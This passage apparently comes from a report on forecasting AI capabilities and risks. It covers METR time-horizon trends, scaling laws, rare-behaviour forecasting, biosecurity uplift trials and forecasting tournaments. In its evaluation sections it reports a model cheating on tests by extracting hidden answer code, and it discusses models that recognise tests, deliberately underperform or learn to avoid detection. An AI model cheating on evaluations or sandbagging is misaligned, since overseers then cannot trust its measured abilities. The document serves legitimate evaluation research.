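Governments can also learn from a weapon's first use against somebody else. NATO devoted one of its twice-yearly innovation competitions to countermeasures against Russian glide bombs before Russia had used them against any member.

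## How AI capabilities are forecast before a model is widely used

A developer can run an AI model thousands of times before releasing it, which no government can do with a nuclear weapon. People estimating a new model's danger therefore have more test results than British planners had about bombing. They can start before the model exists, by extending the trend in earlier models' scores or by predicting its ability from its planned size and from related tests. Once the developer has built it, testers can measure what it does and estimate how often a rare failure will occur among millions of users.

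### Ability as the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known trend in AI capabilities. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length here means the time a skilled human takes. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, and METR uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.

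The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR chooses h and β to best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% success rate, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness of the fall in success as tasks get longer depends on β. If h is 320 minutes and β is 0.6, the model should succeed at 73% of one-hour tasks and 29% of 24-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 32 minutes.

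The horizon measures task difficulty, and models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. One of the method's main authors wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026).

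### Extending the trend

If horizons double every d days, a leading model released x days from now should have a horizon of:

today's horizon × 2^(x/d)

In its January update, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. It also estimated that the horizon doubled every 89 days for models released since 2024, every 131 days for those since 2023 and every 196 days for those since 2019. The fastest and slowest of these rates, applied to the Opus 4.5 estimate, give the following forecasts for 180 days later.

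| Starting horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 170 minutes (low end) | 12 hours | 5 hours |
| 320 minutes (best estimate) | 22 hours | 10 hours |
| 729 minutes (high end) | 49 hours | 23 hours |

Over 180 days, the choice of doubling time changes the central forecast from 10 hours to 22. Over a full year, the two forecasts are 19 hours and 92 hours. A trend that starts in 2024 reflects a change of pace sooner, but it is based on fewer models, and the data do not show which period is better to use. Uncertainty about the starting value matters even more over 180 days, because the top of its interval is more than four times the bottom.

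Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress fail when the pace changes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic's internal data that METR published in November 2026. Anthropic's index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A forecaster who relied on the earlier rate would have expected about half of that year's gain. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

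A slowdown would be just as hard to predict. METR points out that a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first, and that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of where it will level off.

### Why recent horizons are hard to compare

Such a forecast can be properly checked against later models only if METR calculated both values in the same way. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The calculation had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models (METR, 2026). Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

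After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours, about 2.2 times January's figure of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. The January figure still contained the mistake. If correcting it would lower that figure by the full 20%, the horizon grew 2.8 times from one model to the next.

METR's shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. Of the 228 tasks in the January set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. None took longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there are few results left for estimating where its curve crosses 50%, so the results on short tasks strongly affect the estimate.

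METR recalculated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as if the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, despite the better results, because a few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve too flat. METR also recalculated the horizon without the publicly available tasks, and it fell to about 7 hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

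METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so its tasks could not confirm the 22-hour forecast, although a much lower result could have been evidence against it.

The growth rate seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would not affect the doubling time if it multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which might distort the doubling time as well.

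In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Models were weaker where the work required judgement. None of the models' attempts to design new AI evaluations produced results that METR's staff considered useful. Longer tasks should help measure the strongest models, but a new set of tasks also changes what the time horizon measures. When METR moved to its January set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

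### Predicting from scale

A developer planning a new model knows how large it will be, how much text it will learn from and how much computing power training will use. A scaling law relates these quantities to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that loss fell by about 11% each time they multiplied computing power by ten, provided they also increased the size of the model and the amount of text.

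A developer can train several small models, fit a curve to their losses and predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted the model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard such scaling laws as one of the few forecasting inputs with real predictive value in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction.

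Loss is an average over a huge amount of text, very little of which concerns any particular dangerous task. A small improvement in the average could come with a large improvement at finding software flaws, or with none. Developers also train models further after this stage and connect them to tools, which can change a model's abilities without changing the loss that the scaling law predicted.

A model's success at tasks with many steps is especially hard to predict. Suppose an attack requires 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each step right.

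| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A tester who records only whether the whole attack succeeds will see almost no successes until the model is fairly reliable at each step, and then a rapid rise. Scoring the steps separately reveals earlier progress. Small forecasting errors also compound across steps, so if a forecaster expects 90% reliability per step and the model reaches 95%, the whole attack succeeds three times as often as expected. The table is a simplification, because a model that notices and repairs its own mistakes will do better, and a model that lacks an essential skill will keep failing however reliable it is at the rest.

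### Predicting from related tests

Forecasters can also use a model's results on one kind of task to predict its results on another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models' time horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions ranged from 50 to 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. The pattern of growth was similar, but the differences in rate greatly change a forecast. Over a year, a horizon grows fourfold if it doubles every six months and 64-fold if it doubles every two.

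Tests predict performance on ordinary work even less well. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam starts from a rule of thumb that relates METR's horizons to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 80% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes 80% of the time. It has doubled with each rise of about five points on the index. Naam compares the horizons this rule predicts with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that models completed real tasks 80% of the time only when the tasks took a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI or 9 minutes at Google. The predicted horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

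Part of this gap comes from how people measured the tasks. METR's professionals start a task with little background, and an expert who already knows the system may finish it up to ten times faster. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. But a tenfold difference would not explain a 33-fold gap, and real work involves unclear goals and unreliable tools that a benchmark leaves out.

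Success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that its agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. In a breakdown by type of task, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. An official who knew only the 79% figure could easily overestimate how well agents would launch training runs.

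### Getting a model to show what it can do

Pre-deployment evaluation measures a model's capabilities instead of predicting them. The result depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into making a model show its full ability through prompts, tools or further training.

METR first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks. It chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work step by step, and fixes problems that make the model fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set. Reviewers look for cheating and check that the model had enough room to finish. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

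When METR replaced its testing software, it ran several models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 minutes with the new, while GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes with the old and 6.0 minutes with the new. Both models scored significantly higher with the old software, and METR could not say exactly why. The difference nearly disappeared on METR's larger set of tasks.

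A test usually gives a lower bound on a model's ability. If a model completes a task without cheating, it can do that task, at least with the tools it was given. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. After release, thousands of users will have months to try other prompts and build better tools, so one of them may get the model to do a task it failed in testing.

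Cheating can inflate a model's score. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release that summer and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

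| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting the attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although the ability to get around a test's rules can itself be dangerous.

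### When a model recognises the test

METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test might perform below its ability or behave better than it would with ordinary users. METR did not report that GPT-5.6 Sol underperformed deliberately, but because a model might do so, failing a test is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

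Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. A capable model would pass their test 90% of the time, and an incapable one would always fail. A failure then lowers their estimate from 30% to 4%. But if there is a 20% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and deliberately fail, the same result lowers the estimate only to 11%.

More testing does not solve this. After a second failure, the estimate falls to 0.4% if the model always tries its best, but only to 8% if it may underperform, because a model that recognised the first test would probably recognise the second. Testers need a different kind of evidence, such as records of the model's reasoning or of its behaviour in real work.

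OpenAI gave METR access to the model's written reasoning and shared incidents from its use inside the company. METR was somewhat reassured because the misbehaviour it learned about was fairly open, which suggested that OpenAI could catch it. METR might be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less in this way, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

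### From an uncertain score to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government commits to extra safeguards. OpenAI set two such levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Models at the "High" level need strong safeguards before release, and those at the "Critical" level also need them during development.

Thresholds are simple to apply only when the results are clear. When they are not, the decision also depends on whether a developer needs evidence that a model has reached the threshold or evidence that it has not. Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least 30 hours. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, with an interval that extended to 40 hours. A developer that relies on the best estimate would not add the safeguards,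 but one that acts unless it can rule out the threshold would.

The second rule produces "cannot rule out" judgements. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this ability in its earlier models. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards without having determined that the model had the ability.

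A developer that cannot rule out a danger has good reason to apply stricter safeguards if they can be relaxed later and the harm can't be undone. But the phrase "cannot rule out" gives an outsider little idea of how likely the danger is, because it fits a 5% chance as well as a 60% chance. A developer with poor tests will be unable to rule out many dangers, so two developers could classify equally capable models differently. If every new model receives the same classification, the classification no longer helps a government decide which model needs attention first.

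OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and added safeguards for each. OpenAI judged that none of the models reached High in AI self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research.

METR had separately concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This was a reasonable use of the available evidence, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had been an unexpected leap above the trend, only the other benchmarks could have shown it.

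### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A model may behave well in every test and still do something dangerous once millions of people use it. If a behaviour has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each request, it has only a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 requests. Over 10 million requests it is almost certain to occur, with about ten cases expected. By the rule of three, a test of 10,000 requests in which the behaviour never appears is still consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 cases in 10 million requests.

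*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, estimated the probability that each query would produce the behaviour being tested for, rather than recording only whether it did. They called this the query's elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses 999 times and answers once has an elicitation probability of about 0.1%, although a tester who tried it once would probably see a refusal.

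Their forecast depends on the queries with the highest probabilities. They convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises. They take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line that relates each score to the share of queries that score at least as high:

ln(share of queries) = aψ + b

Among n queries in real use, the most dangerous one should be roughly at the level that one query in n reaches. Setting the share to 1/n gives:

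ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The forecaster then converts this score back into a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three types of distribution, and the researchers assume the Gumbel type.

A simplified example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the highest-risk query has a probability of one in 10,000. The line through those two points gives the forecasts.

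| Number of queries | Probability for the highest-risk query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 10 million | 16% |

If a query has a 16% chance of success, a user who tries it ten times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could predict this from a test in which even the most dangerous query almost always failed.

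Many low-risk queries can also add up. If each is sent once, the chance that at least one produces the behaviour is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)...(1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues found that this total could be high in their experiments even when no single query was likely to succeed.

### How accurate the rare-behaviour forecasts were

To test the method on misuse, the researchers used queries seeking instructions for ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model generated 100,000 queries from each prompt. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them and compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 to 90,000 others. For most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer, which takes much less work than collecting many answers and judging each one.

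Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 put the risk of the worst query within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations tested for this measure, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fifty-fold. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a thousandfold on average. Most of these probabilities were tiny, so even large proportional errors were small in absolute terms, but they would still matter to a developer with billions of queries.

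A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because a developer who underestimates the risk is more likely to release a model that needs more work.

The researchers also tested a more realistic measure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They collected many answers to each query and counted those that contained key information about the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 instructions about its role, such as acting as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability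 of a bad answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. But a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The main weakness is that the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. Developers can reduce the problem by drawing test queries from a trial release, but those queries can't include methods nobody has invented yet.

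The researchers never tested a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six and rest on the same ten points. Someone also has to name the behaviour beforehand, so the method gives no protection against a danger nobody has considered.

### From ability to harm

Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities leaves out most of what a government needs to know about the harm, because the same model, with the same test score, can have very different effects in different circumstances. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1% chance of success without AI. On average, one group would succeed every ten years. If a new model raises each group's chance to 3%, the average rises to three successes every ten years, and if ten more groups also try because of the model, it rises to six. But if the groups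 fail mostly because they can't obtain materials or handle them safely, the model may change almost nothing, even if it explains the science perfectly.

In cybersecurity, a model that finds software flaws can help attackers, but defenders can also use it to find and repair those flaws first. Which side benefits more depends on who gets access earlier and how quickly organisations install repairs. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend that officials base safety measures on whether a new capability changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attackers and defenders.

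Researchers can measure how much a model helps people with a task by running an uplift study, in which some people attempt the task with the model and others attempt it without one. A randomised trial has done this for laboratory work in biology. Because the participants are volunteers, these studies can't estimate how many people would attempt a real attack, so those estimates have to come from intelligence services and the police.

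## How AI forecasts turned out, and how forecasters revised them

Between June and October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had forecast unusually accurately in past tournaments. Participants also tried to persuade each other, so the organisers called it the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known, and the organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

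### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

AI did better on well-known tests than either group had thought likely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they had given to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
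| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four results were not independent, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would have been wrong about all of them. The table is therefore evidence of one large misjudgement, which was worse among the superforecasters than among the experts. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 2 in 1,000 by the experts'.

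The same people were too hopeful about climate technology, so they were not simply sceptical of new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Superforecasters were closer on both climate questions, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse. Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, beat the typical participant. Assuming no change works well when most questions concern rare events that don't happen, though it could not have predicted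 the olympiad result. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but did not beat extending the trend.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. This gives governments little reason to trust forecasters about AI's dangers just because they were right about AI tests.

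### Forecasts made since 2025

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, still underestimated how quickly it would improve. He joined the institute's standing panel of AI forecasters in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

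Most of the panel also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it passed $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also underestimated small gains in test scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled the number of problems it can solve, and another doubling or two brings a score that people notice.

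Some forecasts were good. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median survey respondent was about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, and fairly close on two other tests. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had argued that Cybench was hard but hadn't looked at how fast scores were rising. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Raising every forecast on the assumption that forecasters underestimate AI would have made those predictions worse.

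### A warning sign that arrived early

Knowing that AI will pass a test is useful to a government only if the result changes someone's estimate of harm. To examine that link, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached various levels of ability.

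In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030, but in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the non-profit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched such a team.

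The two medians fit together only if the experts thought early success on the test unlikely. For a single forecaster, if q is the chance that AI passes and r is the risk if it does not, then:

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r cannot be negative, q can be at most 20%. Once AI had passed the test, a forecaster who held these views and learned nothing else should have raised the estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%. The experts had never seen AI help anyone cause an epidemic, so the 1.5% was itself a guess about how much the test mattered, and the increase does not establish that the danger rose by the same factor.

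### A trial with 153 novices

A few months later, researchers at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, tested whether AI helped beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

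Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. The researchers supplied the equipment and materials but no protocols, and participants had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

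Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. With so few successes, the result is weak evidence for or against small or moderate effects. The group with AI succeeded 0.79 times as often, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have greatly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

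The results showed some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 69% of participants completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers then pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered beforehand.

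### What forecasters had expected from the trial

The institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results.

| Median forecast of the share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
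| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial's designers had been more optimistic than the median forecaster, planning for 19% without AI and 40% with it.

The gap between the 27% forecast and the result is too large to be explained by chance. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, four or fewer of the 77 people would succeed in about one in a million such trials. If it had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, that would happen in about one in 280 trials.

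Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but it is still uncertain whether they also overestimated the proportional benefit of AI. Their overall medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the trial's results are consistent with anything from a loss of about 9 points to a gain of about 6, so the expected gain was too large. But the same medians also imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial cannot rule that out because its interval for this ratio extends to 2.62.

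The virologists made the worst forecasts of how many people would finish, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is for beginners. But they expected AI to raise the success rate only from 30% to 40%, a factor of 1.3, which is close to the researchers' pooled estimate. Superforecasters expected the rate to double. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that generalists understand biological risk better than virologists.

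Hong and colleagues add that forecasters also tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments. Some of this error may therefore have nothing to do with AI.

### Why test scores and practical help differ

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. Superforecasters were the least accurate group on the 2022 questions about AI tests but the most accurate on the laboratory trial. One explanation is that they expect less change than specialists do, which would have made their forecasts worse when test scores rose fast and better when few beginners succeeded.

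Novices who use an AI model fail to draw on part of its ability even before they enter a laboratory. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives results from several studies that used the Virology Capabilities Test. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%. Novices who could use AI scored 28%. A novice may not know what to ask, or may reject a correct answer because a wrong one sounds just as plausible.

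Laboratory work adds other obstacles. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. Heavier AI users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. The models also made mistakes, particularly in the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

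How quickly the trial goes out of date depends on which obstacle mattered most. Better models can correct bad advice, but they may do less for someone who lacks hands-on practice. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that incorrect advice was frequent and that 2026 models gave better advice. This weakens the trial as evidence about current models. But nobody followed the new advice in a laboratory, and SecureBio, which took part in the study, also created the virology test on which models do so well.

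No published trial appears to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Participants in the original trial got GPT-5 about two weeks before it ended, and the newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, only four days before. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what repeat trials would find. The median forecast for the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The forecasters had just overestimated the result of one trial and now expected slow change, so they may underestimate the results of later trials.

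The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would face. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more skill than these beginners, or better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

Similar gaps between tests and practice appear in software. Naam compared benchmark trends with OpenAI's internal work and found that the gap was also growing. Between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon (the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time) grew much more slowly on OpenAI's real tasks than Naam would have expected from METR's trend.

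### A risk estimate that moved only slightly

Parry and colleagues also asked the 77 forecasters about the chance of a large outbreak caused by people in 2028. AI had already passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, but the median forecast was 0.3%, the same as the experts' earlier baseline.

The two figures are not fully comparable. The first is the median of 46 experts, and the second comes from a mostly different mix of specialists and superforecasters. The first survey asked about an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, while the second asked about an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, which should be somewhat more likely. The second group may have thought the risk was lower from the start, without anyone having changed their mind.

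Another possible reason is that experts asked in 2024 or 2025 to imagine AI matching top virologists pictured a world in which AI had also changed biology in many other ways. When a model passed the test, those other changes had not happened. A conditional forecast can therefore overstate the effect of its condition, even if the forecaster answered honestly.

Three months after the first round, 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Laboratory skill is only one thing an attacker needs, so even a surprising result could reasonably lower the estimate by only a third. By the same reasoning, the median forecaster had expected to only about double the estimate if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

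Forecasters disagreed with each other by far more than the median moved. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then forecasters had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so they may have copied one another rather than learned more about the risk.

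### Timelines that moved in both directions

While this panel was lowering its estimate of one danger, other forecasters were revising when they expected AI to take over AI research. The best-known are at the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding in 2027 and then quickly improves itself to superintelligence.

The scenario used 2027 because the forecasters considered it the most likely single year. The most likely year is different from the median, the date by which they thought there was a 50% chance. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, less to every other year, and spreads half the probability beyond 2029, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029. Many news reports overlooked the difference, so later changes looked larger than they were.

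| Date | Published forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI most likely to automate coding in 2027, with superintelligence later that year |
| December 2025 | Autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the group's model |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027, according to all the forecasters who signed the update |

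The rows concern different milestones, and the earlier ones mix a model's results with individuals' opinions, so subtracting the dates would be misleading. The shift to later dates is still clear enough. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported it and quoted Kokotajlo, the project's leader, saying that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. At the time, he expected the change around 2030.

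Within a year, the group switched from moving its forecasts later to moving them earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. Eli Lifland's median forecast for its arrival moved from about 2030 to 2027. The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's index of model ability had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before.

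METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the increase in speed was due to AI helping with research. The rate of progress had risen by 90%, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, METR's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. METR now wrote that its model had been wrong and proposed several explanations, but could not decide between them.

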